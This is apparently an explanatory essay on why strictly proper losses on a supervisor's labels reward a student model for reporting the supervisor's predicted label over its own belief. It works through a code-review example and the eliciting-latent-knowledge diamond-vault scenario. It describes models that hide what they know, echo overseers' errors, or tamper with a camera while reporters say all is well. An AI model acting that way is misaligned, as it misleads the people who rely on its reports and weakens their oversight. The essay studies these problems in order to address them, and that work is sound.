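# Which training losses reward a model for reporting beliefs that differ from its supervisor's

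## Beliefs, labels and reports: the problem and an example

Fine-tuning trains a general-purpose language model for a particular job. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further on a much smaller set of examples with answers attached. The answers are called labels, the person or model that supplies them is the supervisor, and the model that learns from them is the student. The supervisor is often a person who reads each example and gives a verdict, but it can also be a smaller model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much weaker GPT-2.

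A loss is a number that measures how far the student's output is from the label on each example. Suppose the student outputs a probability r that the answer is "yes", and the loss is the squared error (r − ỹ)², where the supervisor's label ỹ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". An output of 0.9 then gives a loss of 0.01 if the supervisor says yes and 0.81 if the supervisor says no. The true answer, y, does not appear in the formula. The training program adjusts the student's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many examples. The outputs a loss rewards are therefore the ones that make it lowest on average. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate the student's answers instead of writing their own, the number is a reward, and training increases it.

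This matters mainly because supervisors don't always know more than the models they train, and such cases are increasingly common. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then had people from the same pool review it. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example, but they caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than language models did. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had labelled "flawless".

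Those were 2024 models. Anthropic reported in its announcement of *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The model also found a vulnerability in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

A student can know more than its supervisor because it observes more, or because it understands more of what they both observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. Johann Galle could observe Neptune in 1846, when other astronomers could only infer it, because he had the telescope. A drone may send all its laser-ranging data to a human operator who can't interpret it. Code review is closer to the drone example, because everyone reads the same text and the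 student gets more out of it. Part of the difference can be patience. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of their reviewers' shortfall to shorter reviews, missing domain knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs, in that order of importance. One of the scientists who assessed AI-written peer reviews for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) remarked that a human reviewer would never have opened the raw code where the AI found a flaw.

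### A program with a subtle bug

Suppose a student reviews a program and, given everything it knows, assigns a probability of 0.9 to the program containing a subtle bug. Its supervisor is a human reviewer who labels each program "bug" or "clean". The reviewer flags 20% of bugs of this kind and mistakenly flags 5% of clean programs. The student has seen enough of the reviewer's labels to know both rates.

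There are now three numbers to keep apart. The student's belief, p, is the probability that its own knowledge gives to the true answer being "yes, there is a bug": 0.9. Its label prediction, q, is the probability that its knowledge gives to the supervisor answering "yes". The supervisor can flag the program because the bug is there and the supervisor caught it, or because the program is clean and the supervisor slipped, so

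q = 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.185.

The report, r, is what the student outputs. It may equal p, q, or neither. A student that reports q when its belief is p is imitating, and it repeats the supervisor's errors wherever it can predict them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls a question-answerer of this kind a human simulator. An answer of 0.185 is reasonable for "will the reviewer flag this?" but very poor for "is there a bug?", because even a student that was certain of the bug would put q at only 0.20.

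By comparison, a supervisor with no particular blind spot might get the answer wrong at random 30% of the time, on both buggy and clean programs. With the same belief of 0.9, the model's label prediction would be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

| | Code-review example | Mild variant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the supervisor flags a buggy program | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Chance that the supervisor flags a clean program | 0.05 | 0.30 |
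| Student's belief p | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Label prediction q | 0.185 | 0.66 |
| Lowest and highest possible q | 0.05 and 0.20 | 0.30 and 0.70 |
| Likelier label | "clean" | "bug" |

Real supervisors probably fall somewhere between the two columns. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each label as a noisy measurement of a hidden truth, and criticises the habit of treating labelling errors as random. Some errors come from ambiguous items and some from a labeller's temporary lapses, but others come from a labeller's systematic tendencies, and those are the ones a capable student can learn to predict. Burns and colleagues similarly point out that when small models act as supervisors, their errors depend on the example, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

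The student's confidence is also realistic. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested the repairs that AI reviewers proposed after correctly rejecting a buggy program. In 3,391 of 3,643 reviews (93.1%), the repaired program passed the tests that the original had failed, which is hard to do without finding the bug. But more than 400 times, the reviewers rejected a correct program and proposed a "fix" for it, so the student has reason to keep some doubt.

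### What it could mean for a model to believe something

Nobody can observe the 0.9 directly. For "belief" to mean anything here, there must be some way to measure it other than taking the student's report at face value. Researchers have tried roughly three ways.

One way to estimate what a model knows is to train it on true answers and see what it then outputs. Burns and colleagues do this to get their "strong ceiling", which they describe as "everything the strong model knows". This is a sensible benchmark for experiments, but it requires true answers, which nobody has for questions beyond the supervisor's ability. The training may also teach the model new things as well as bring out what it already knew.

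Another way is to read the belief off the student's internal activations with a probe, a small separate model trained to classify them as true or false. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually recovered the right answer anyway. The best method closed 89% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful contexts (in AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates true from false), and 75% on questions harder than those the probe was trained on. This is good evidence that a model's output can differ from its belief, which is all that the distinction between p and r requires.

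It is weaker evidence that any given probe detects belief. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes with near-perfect scores on plain statements misclassified almost all negated statements at some layers. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) says that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein count an internal representation as belief-like only to the degree that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, where use means that the model relies on the representation to decide what to output.

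The oldest approach is to look at bets. Offer a person a dollar if P or a dollar if Q, and the choice reveals which one they think likelier. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that this carries over to language models, which cannot receive payment and may not care about money. (Fine-tuning escapes that particular objection. A loss changes the weights whether or not the model cares about it.)

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this doubt with a test that assumes nothing about what the model wants. They asked for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. If the decision carried information about the true outcome that the stated probability lacked, the model had information that it did not report. They found such unreported information on medical diagnosis tasks, though little of it in the strongest models. In *Beliefs and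 Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 different questions, some of them bets, about each of 500 cases in three domains, including kidney-disease screening and the party game Werewolf. For capable models, a single hidden number per case accounted for all the responses very well. In the best models, the probability given when asked directly captured over 90% of that number's predictive power.

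So it seems reasonable to write a capable student's belief as one number, with two cautions. First, the number changes as the model reasons. In the two models that Smolin and Wilder examined for this, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. Second, coherence can't rule out imitation. A student that reported and acted on q would pass the tests of Yamin and colleagues, because with fixed error rates q rises whenever p does and carries the same information as p.

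### Honest, truthful and calibrated

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it states only (or almost only) what is true. For a student that reports probabilities, honesty means r = p. Suppose the program turns out to be clean. The student that reported 0.9 was honest, but wrong on this occasion. If a student with the same belief answered "clean" because the reviewer would have, it was right without being honest. That student needn't have been lying, though, under the definition in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which requires an intent to make someone believe a falsehood. It may have answered "clean" simply because that answer got a lower loss in training.

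An accuracy score cannot substitute for an honesty score, because a model that knows more is not necessarily more honest. Ren and colleagues took a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, and compared this with its answer under pressure. Across 27 models of the time, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and were if anything less honest (−0.60). The pressure came from prompts rather than labels, so these results provide little evidence about fine-tuning on a supervisor's errors.

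Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard, partly because an outsider can check it without determining what a machine believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that honesty has no operational definition when researchers can't tell what a model believes. Both points are fair, but honesty is still the sensible target here, because a reviewer who misses four in five subtle bugs can't reliably check truthfulness either, and no training signal can make a student report more truth than it knows.

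Calibration is a separate property, and it is always relative to a specific outcome. A student is calibrated to the true answer if 90% of the programs to which it assigns 0.9 contain a bug, and calibrated to the label if the supervisor flags 90% of them. Suppose the student's belief is 0.9 for each of 1,000 programs, and that this belief is calibrated to the true answer. Then 900 programs have a bug and 100 are clean. The supervisor flags 180 of the buggy programs and 5 of the clean ones. A student that reports 0.185 for each program is perfectly calibrated to the labels, but its reports underestimate the number of programs with bugs by a factor of almost five. Honesty doesn't guarantee calibration either. Yamin and colleagues note that an agent can hold a miscalibrated belief in good faith.

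### Hard labels, soft labels and the performance gap

The reviewer in the example gives each program a hard label, which is a single choice. A soft label is a probability. Burns and colleagues used soft labels from the weak model for their 22 language datasets and hard labels for chess puzzles, where the label was the weak model's top choice of move. Soft labels keep some information that hard labels lose, since a program with a 0.45 probability of having a bug and one with a 0.02 probability both round to "clean". But soft labels don't help when the supervisor can't see the bug, because it will give the bug a low probability.

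To measure how far a student gets beyond its supervisor, Burns and colleagues use the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

The student is trained on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on true answers. A PGR of 1 means that the student performs as well as the ceiling, and 0 means that it does no better than its supervisor.

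PGR is calculated from the share of right answers, so it can completely fail to reveal imitation. For example, a student's belief that a program has a bug might be 0.9 for half of a batch and 0.1 for the rest, calibrated in both cases, so that half of the programs have bugs. Answering from its beliefs, the student would be right 90% of the time, which serves as the ceiling. The mild supervisor is right 70% of the time. A student that imitates this supervisor reports 0.66 when its belief is 0.9 and 0.34 when its belief is 0.1. Each report is on the same side of 0.5 as the belief, so the student also scores 90% and gets a perfect PGR of 1, even though all its reports are label predictions. The original reviewer is right on 57.5% of the batch, and a student that imitates this reviewer never reports more than 0.185. It therefore calls every program clean and scores 50%, which is worse than its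 supervisor and gives a PGR of about −0.23.

Somebody deciding whether to ship the program needs the 0.9. With 0.66 they would worry too little, and with 0.185 they would probably ship the bug. The student has the better number, but training can score it only against the supervisor's labels. The problem is to find which losses make r = 0.9 the student's best report.

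## What a proper scoring rule rewards when the supervisor supplies the outcome

Weather forecasters faced an earlier version of this problem. A forecaster who privately puts the chance of rain at 70% might announce 90% if bolder forecasts score better. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier looked for a scoring method that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). He proposed the squared error. In 1956 John McCarthy stated the general condition for such a method.

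Suppose the forecaster gives an event probability t and reports r. A scoring rule sets a loss ℓ(r, 1) if the event happens and ℓ(r, 0) if it doesn't, so the forecaster's expected loss is

L(r; t) = t·ℓ(r, 1) + (1 − t)·ℓ(r, 0).

The rule is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than r = t. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. The word "strictly" matters, because a rule that gave every forecaster the same loss would be proper and useless. (Some authors count scores as rewards and look for the maximum. The signs flip and nothing else changes.)

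### The log and Brier losses

Developers usually fine-tune language models with the log loss, also called cross-entropy. It equals −ln r nats if the outcome is "yes" and −ln(1 − r) nats if it is "no". The Brier loss is the squared error from the previous section, which is (1 − r)² for "yes" and r² for "no".

To find the best report under either loss, write out the expected loss and differentiate it with respect to r. For the Brier loss,

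L = t(1 − r)² + (1 − t)r², and dL/dr = 2(r − t).

For the log loss,

L = −t ln r − (1 − t) ln(1 − r), and dL/dr = (r − t) / (r(1 − r)).

Both derivatives are negative when r < t and positive when r > t. So the expected loss falls until the report reaches t and then rises, and its only minimum is at r = t.

Many reasonable-looking losses fail this test. Absolute error is the distance between the report and the outcome. Under it, a forecaster whose belief is 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.18 when reporting 0.9 but only 0.10 when reporting 1, so it does best by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss the same flaw in the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers, is proper but not strictly proper. It treats every report above 0.5 as a "yes",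 so a forecaster with a belief of 0.9 has the same expected loss whether it reports 0.6 or 0.9.

### Expected loss as a tangent line

A single theorem describes all of the infinitely many strictly proper losses. McCarthy and the statistician Leonard Savage gave early versions, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a general one. The theorem is easy to picture for yes-or-no outcomes.

Let H(t) be the expected loss of an honest report when the outcome has probability t. For any fixed report r, the expected loss L(r; t) is a straight line in t, because it averages two fixed losses with weights t and 1 − t. Under a proper loss, no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one, so H(t) is the value of the lowest of these lines at t. The minimum of a set of straight lines never bends upwards, so H is concave.

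The theorem also works in the other direction. Take any smooth, strictly concave curve H on the interval from 0 to 1, and define

ℓ(r, 1) = H(r) + (1 − r)H′(r) and ℓ(r, 0) = H(r) − rH′(r).

The result is a strictly proper loss. It is the Brier loss when H(r) = r(1 − r) and the log loss when H is the Shannon entropy, H(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

Averaging the two formulas with weights t and 1 − t gives L(r; t) = H(r) + (t − r)H′(r). This is the tangent to the curve at r, read off at t. A tangent to a strictly concave curve lies above it everywhere except at the point of contact, so the expected loss splits into two parts:

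L(r; t) = H(t) + d(r, t).

H(t) is irreducible. It comes from the uncertainty of the outcome itself, and no report can remove it. The other part, d(r, t), is the gap between tangent and curve, called the divergence. It is zero when r = t and positive otherwise. For the Brier loss the divergence is (r − t)². For the log loss it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

d(r, t) = t ln(t/r) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − r)).

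### Putting the label in place of the true answer

Nothing in the theory says what the outcome has to be. It is whatever the training program puts into the formula, and in fine-tuning on a supervisor's labels that is ỹ. The student's probability for ỹ = 1 is the label prediction q, so

L(r; q) = H(q) + d(r, q).

The report r affects the expected loss only through d(r, q), which is zero when r equals the label prediction q and positive otherwise. An honest report of the model's own belief, r = p, has an expected loss exactly d(p, q) higher than imitation, r = q. Every strictly proper loss on the supervisor's labels is therefore minimized by reporting the label prediction.

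This result covers one example, but training averages the loss over many. For a whole dataset, Waghmare and Ziegel state that the average expected loss is lowest only when the report for practically every input equals the probability of the scored outcome given that input, and that this holds for strictly proper losses and no others. Applying this requires enough labels for the average training loss to approximate the expected loss, and a student flexible enough to give a separate report for each kind of example it can distinguish. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that the formula used to get q = 0.185 for the code reviewer still holds when the supervisor's error rates vary from one example to the next.

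Here is the calculation for the code-review example, where p = 0.9 and q = 0.185. Under the log loss, the honest report costs

−0.185 ln 0.9 − 0.815 ln 0.1 ≈ 1.90 nats,

while reporting 0.185 costs about 0.48. Under the Brier loss, the honest report costs 0.185 × 0.1² + 0.815 × 0.9² ≈ 0.66, and the label prediction costs 0.185 × 0.815 ≈ 0.15. The table sets these beside the losses that the student would expect if someone scored it on the true answers.

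| Expected loss | Report 0.9 | Report 0.185 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on the reviewer's labels | 1.90 | 0.48 |
| Brier loss on the reviewer's labels | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Log loss on the true answers | 0.33 | 1.54 |
| Brier loss on the true answers | 0.09 | 0.60 |

So honestly reporting 0.9 raises the student's loss by 1.42 nats, or 0.51 Brier points, per program. With the mild supervisor, whose label prediction was 0.66, the increases are only 0.21 and 0.06, but training would still move the student away from 0.9 because they are positive.

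The same result holds in meteorology. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, found that when observers record the weather with errors, proper scores favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth, so they can rank the worse forecaster of the actual weather higher. They can also hide a real change in a forecaster's skill if the quality of the observations changes over time. One of Ferro's examples uses tornado data. A tornado that nobody sees may never be recorded, so a forecaster who allows for this will score better by forecasting fewer tornadoes in sparsely populated areas.

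In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small language model to predict people's replies in everyday conversations. Training on the log probability of the person's actual next reply, which is the log loss with the sign reversed, raised the average log probability of real replies in unseen conversations from −3.56 to −1.72. When the model also reasoned before answering, and training rewarded the reasoning only for making the real reply more probable, the average rose to −1.24. In a blind test, annotators preferred this model's reply to the real one about half the time, compared with 36.5% before training.

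Gandhi and colleagues also tried a reward that wasn't a proper score, in which another language model judged how closely the student's reply matched the real one in meaning and content. The judge's ratings rose throughout training, but the log probability of real replies fell to −4.4 without reasoning and to −10.2 with it. Only the proper loss did what the theory predicts. The experiment shows that a student can use its reasoning to predict people when the loss rewards that. It can't show a model giving up a belief of its own, because a conversation has no true answer apart from what the person said.

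In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a Brier term to a reinforcement learning reward for correct answers. They proved that expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals the probability that its answer is correct. They used answer keys for grading, but if a supervisor graded the answers, the confidence with the highest expected reward would be the probability that the supervisor approves the answer.

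### What a different proper loss would change

One might hope to escape by choosing the loss more carefully. Gneiting and Raftery describe a representation, due to Schervish, that makes it clear why this can't work within the strictly proper family. Think of people who act on the report only if it exceeds some threshold c. One developer holds back a program if the chance of a bug is above 5%, another if it is above 50%. Each proper loss corresponds to a set of weights w(c) on these thresholds, and for a report above the outcome's probability its divergence is

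d(r, t) = ∫ (c − t) w(c) dc, with c running from t to r.

The Brier loss weights all thresholds equally. The log loss uses weights proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)), which are very large near 0 and 1, so it penalizes honesty especially heavily when the student is confident. If the student's belief about the buggy program were 0.99 instead of 0.9, its label prediction would be about 0.20. The extra expected loss from reporting its belief instead of its label prediction would rise from 1.42 to 3.19 nats under the log loss, but only from 0.51 to 0.63 under the Brier loss.

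A loss is strictly proper only if it puts some weight on every interval of thresholds, including the one between q and p when they differ. Honesty therefore always increases the student's expected loss. The designer can make this increase small by putting little weight on that interval. To make it zero, the designer would have to remove all the weight between 0.185 and 0.9. A report of 0.3 or 0.5 would then do as well as 0.9, so the loss would no longer penalize honesty, but it wouldn't reward it either.

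This is roughly what happens with the zero-one loss, which has all its weight at 0.5. Menon and colleagues prove that if a labelling error is equally likely whichever answer is true, and less than 50% likely on every example, then p and q always fall on the same side of 0.5, so the best yes-or-no answer is the same on noisy labels as on true ones. The mild supervisor meets this condition, but the original reviewer doesn't, because they miss 80% of bugs and wrongly flag only 5% of clean programs.

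Even under the mild supervisor, 0.5 is the only threshold that gives the same decisions whether it is applied to the student's label predictions or to its beliefs. Suppose a developer holds back every program with more than a 20% chance of a bug. If the student believes a program has a 10% chance of one, its label prediction is 0.34, so a developer who uses that prediction holds the program back unnecessarily. Menon and colleagues show that correcting any threshold other than 0.5 requires knowing the supervisor's error rate on that particular example.

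The choice of loss does matter for students that can't reach q. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The loss therefore determines which flawed approximation of q scores best. Propriety alone doesn't determine whether that approximation is closer to the student's belief, which depends on both the loss and the student's limits.

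### When the label prediction equals the belief

None of this is a problem when p and q coincide. If the supervisor flags a buggy program with probability a and a clean one with probability b, then q = ap + b(1 − p), and q equals p exactly when

(1 − a)p = b(1 − p).

In words, the student must expect as many missed bugs as false alarms among programs of this kind. A perfect supervisor (a = 1, b = 0) meets this condition whatever the student believes. The code reviewer meets it only where the student's belief is about 0.06, and the mild supervisor only at 0.5. More generally, the labels have to be unbiased given everything the student knows, not just on average across the dataset, because a student that can tell where the supervisor flags too much and where it flags too little will learn both tendencies.

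A supervisor that knows more than the student can meet the condition without being perfect. In *RevealBelief*, a 2026 work on spatial reasoning, the teacher sees views of a scene that the student doesn't. *RevealBelief* proves that if the teacher's probabilities are exactly right given everything it sees, the student's best report is also exactly right given what the student sees, because the teacher's extra information averages out. A weak supervisor lacks information that the student has, and averaging over what the supervisor sees can't restore it.

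Developers can also obtain true answers for some examples, perhaps by paying experts to spend a week on each. If the student can't tell which examples these are, its best report is a weighted average of p and q. For programs like the one in the example, the best report rises from 0.185 to about 0.26 if a random 10% have true answers, and to about 0.54 if half do. But if the student can recognise the programs that experts will check, its best report is 0.9 on those and 0.185 on the rest.

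### What soft labels change

If the supervisor gives a soft label s, the loss compares the student's report r with s, and the student's best report is its expectation of s, which is the supervisor's average stated probability given what the student knows. This is a textbook result for squared error. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005) extends it to all Bregman losses, which include the log loss, and shows that under mild conditions no other losses have this property. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) considers the log loss when one teacher's probabilities vary with what it sees. It splits the expected divergence exactly into the disagreement among the teacher's own predictions, which the student can't affect, and the student's divergence from their average.

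The effect of soft labels depends on how the supervisor would otherwise produce hard labels. If it would choose "bug" at random with probability s, the student's best report is the same with hard and soft labels. Soft labels still help in that case because they vary less from example to example, so the student needs fewer labels to get close to the same target. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) traces this benefit to earlier work on training with a teacher's probabilities. If the supervisor would instead round its probabilities to the nearest verdict, soft labels change the target.

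They can move it a long way. Suppose half of all programs have a subtle bug, and the code reviewer knows this and also knows its own error rates. When it spots a problem, it should put the chance of a bug at 0.8. When it spots nothing, it should still say 0.46, because it misses most bugs. These soft labels are perfectly calibrated to the true answer. For a program with p = 0.9, the reviewer spots a problem 18.5% of the time, so the student's best report is

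0.185 × 0.8 + 0.815 × 0.46 ≈ 0.52.

That is much better than 0.185, and the student's expected extra log loss for reporting honestly drops from 1.42 to 0.47 nats. But for a program with p = 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.48. A perfectly calibrated supervisor with soft labels would therefore train the student to report almost the same number for both programs, even though the student can separate them very well.

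In principle, the student's knowledge can still be recovered from the small difference between 0.52 and 0.48 or from the hard-label predictions. Anyone who knew the reviewer's error rates could invert the formula for q to recover p. Ferro's error-corrected scores and those in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) build such a correction into the loss. With an uncorrected proper loss, the probability the student reports still reflects the reviewer's error rates.

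### Does the student have to want a low loss?

The theory of scoring rules was developed for people, who prefer good scores and can work out how to get them. Some alignment researchers object to describing neural networks this way. In their view, a loss or a reward is a rule for changing weights, and a model trained with it need not aim for a good score. If they are right, it would be a mistake to conclude that the student imitates its supervisor in order to score well.

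The derivation doesn't assume that the student has motives, because "reward" here is shorthand for the direction in which training moves the report. Suppose 1,000 programs look alike to the student, which gives each a probability p = 0.9 of having a bug and currently reports r = 0.9. The reviewer has labelled 815 of them "clean" (ỹ = 0) and 185 "bug" (ỹ = 1). The derivative of the Brier loss is 2(r − ỹ), so each "clean" label pushes the report down with a strength of 1.8, and each "bug" label pushes it up with a strength of 0.2. The total push is 1,467 downward and 37 upward. The two balance only when the report falls to 0.185, the fraction of programs the reviewer labelled "bug".

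The objection is stronger in reinforcement learning, where only the answers the model produces are scored. If the model never produces a certain kind of answer, reward can't reinforce it, and training may never approach the optimum. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because the label on each training example applies whatever the model outputs.

Training may not reach this minimum, however. The larger the divergence, the fewer labels it takes to distinguish imitation from honesty. With the original reviewer, each label favours 0.185 over 0.9 by a factor of about four on average (e to the power 1.42), and ten labels favour it by a factor of more than a million. With the mild supervisor, ten labels favour 0.66 over 0.9 by a factor of only about eight. These figures assume that the student has one rate to learn. If the errors depend on fine details of each example, a student with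 limited capacity or a short training run may never fit them, and its report may stay closer to p.

The optimum also does not determine how the student arrives at its report. A student that outputs 0.185 may believe there is a bug and predict that the reviewer will miss it. Or training may have damaged its knowledge, so that it no longer recognises bugs of this kind and sincerely reports 0.185. The loss is the same in both cases. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on how training selects AI motivations, makes the general point that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. Here, a developer who found a way to get the student to report its own belief would learn about the bug only from the first student.

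## Honest answers and predicted answers: eliciting latent knowledge

A model that has learned to report its supervisor's likely answer may still know the true one. Writing for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano and colleagues called the task of getting the model to report the true answer "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. They wanted a training method that would work whatever form the model's knowledge took. Their main example is a vault with a diamond in it.

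### The diamond and the camera

An AI operates the vault's locks, doors and defences, and a camera films the diamond. Part of the AI is a predictor, a network that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve of.

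Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it always shows a diamond. The predicted footage would look perfect. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering in its internal state, and that representation is the latent knowledge.

The developers add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple scenarios in which a weaker AI runs the vault and a person can see everything that happens. The predictor and reporter together are the student, and the person who answers the training questions is the supervisor.

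Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's state and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

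| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it on camera | No | No |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the footage | No | Yes |

In the notation of the code-review example, the translator reports the belief p and the simulator reports the label prediction q.

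### Why the labels don't favour the translator

The argument that ordinary training won't reliably produce the translator has four steps:

1. Training uses only questions that the supervisor can label.
2. Where the labels are right, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss.
3. Where the labels are wrong in ways the student can predict, the simulator has the lower loss.
4. So no loss calculated from the labels alone favours the translator.

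The conclusion holds for every strictly proper loss, but it needs some care with other losses. Take absolute error and the mild supervisor, who is wrong at random 30% of the time. A student with a belief of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.37 if it reports 0.9 and 0.45 if it reports its label prediction of 0.66. Here a loss on the labels really does score honesty above imitation. (It scores a report of 1 better still.)

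No such loss can favour honesty for every possible pattern of supervisor errors, because the expected loss of a report depends on the student's belief p only through the label prediction q. The code reviewer flags a program with probability 0.185 when the student is 90% sure of a bug. A perfect reviewer flags a program with the same probability when the student is 18.5% sure. The best report is therefore the same in both cases, although the honest reports are 0.9 and 0.185. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs information beyond the labels, such as the supervisor's error rates or the student's internal workings.

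### Labels from someone who knows more

Developers can get reliable labels for more questions by taking them from someone who knows more than the observer. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. A human operator plans a fake theft that uses flaw 9. An observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and says the diamond is safe. If the operator supplies the training label instead of the observer, a reporter that simulates the observer gets the question wrong and the translator gets it right.

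These labels also reward a better simulator. A reporter could reason with human concepts but more thoroughly than any person, checking all 100 flaws. Christiano and colleagues point out that this reporter would miss the operator's trick only when the predictor missed it too, in which case the translator would also be wrong. Nothing in training would then distinguish this reporter from the translator. Their answers would differ later if the AI found an attack based on physics that people don't understand, such as a harmless-looking pattern of activity that corrupts the camera's memory.

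"Human simulator" is a slightly misleading name for such a reporter, because the reporter doesn't copy human mistakes. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the difficulty is a lack of knowledge, not a desire to look good to people. The reporter works out answers for itself instead of reading them from the predictor, so it lacks the knowledge that hard questions require. If this is right, rewarding the reporter for sincerity wouldn't help, because a sincere reporter could still leave most of the predictor's knowledge unused.

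AI assistants could further extend the range of reliable labels by helping supervisors understand more. But Christiano and colleagues doubt that assisted supervisors can always keep up with the model, because training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than anything resembling science. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, with a model that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second model could take far more resources to train.

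In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals, which earned $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. Some entrants suggested training on a series of increasingly careful judges, hoping that the model would extrapolate to the truth. It might instead extrapolate to a judge somewhat more careful than the last one, who would still miss some kinds of tampering.

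Better labels still help because they shrink the set of questions on which the two reporters differ. That may be enough for a model only slightly ahead of its supervisors, but better labels can't guarantee that the reporters agree on every question.

### Removing the doubtful labels

If predictable errors give the simulator its lower loss, developers might remove them, and Christiano and colleagues list several ways to try. The loss could penalise an answer only when the supervisor is confident that some alternative is better. An AI critic could point out how the supervisor might be wrong, which should be fairly easy for a model that can predict both the truth and the supervisor's judgement. Developers could also find the few examples that most influence how the reporter answers disputed questions, and relabel or discard them.

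The labels would have to contain very few errors. If the translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, the error rate has to be well below one in 10,000. With a billion examples, Christiano and colleagues suggest aiming for one in a billion. They consider this achievable for questions that people can answer very confidently.

It is much harder when the supervisor is confidently wrong, as the code reviewer is. In the earlier batch of 1,000 programs, the reviewer misses 720 of the 900 bugs and wrongly flags 5 clean programs. Suppose the reviewer has doubts about half of the missed bugs and nothing else, and the developers drop those 360 labels. Of the remaining 640 programs, 540 (84%) have a bug, but the reviewer has flagged only 185 (29%), so the student's best report on these programs is still far too low. For the labels to be unbiased, the developers would have to drop all but 5 of the 720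 missed bugs, which would almost require knowing where the bugs are.

Such filtering also leaves mostly questions that people find easy, and the translator and the simulator give the same answers to those. Even perfect filtering would therefore only make the two reporters score equally well.

### Whether honest answering is simpler

When two reporters have the same loss, which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) describes the optimistic view, which he found common among machine-learning researchers. On this view, there may be a simple way to translate what a model knows into natural language, and if so, training on easy questions may find it.

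Simplicity seems to favour the translator at first. The translator needs something like a dictionary that maps each human concept to its form in the predictor's state, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* adds that a student trained on correct answers would probably learn to work out the answers, because predicting what a person would say takes the same reasoning plus an extra step.

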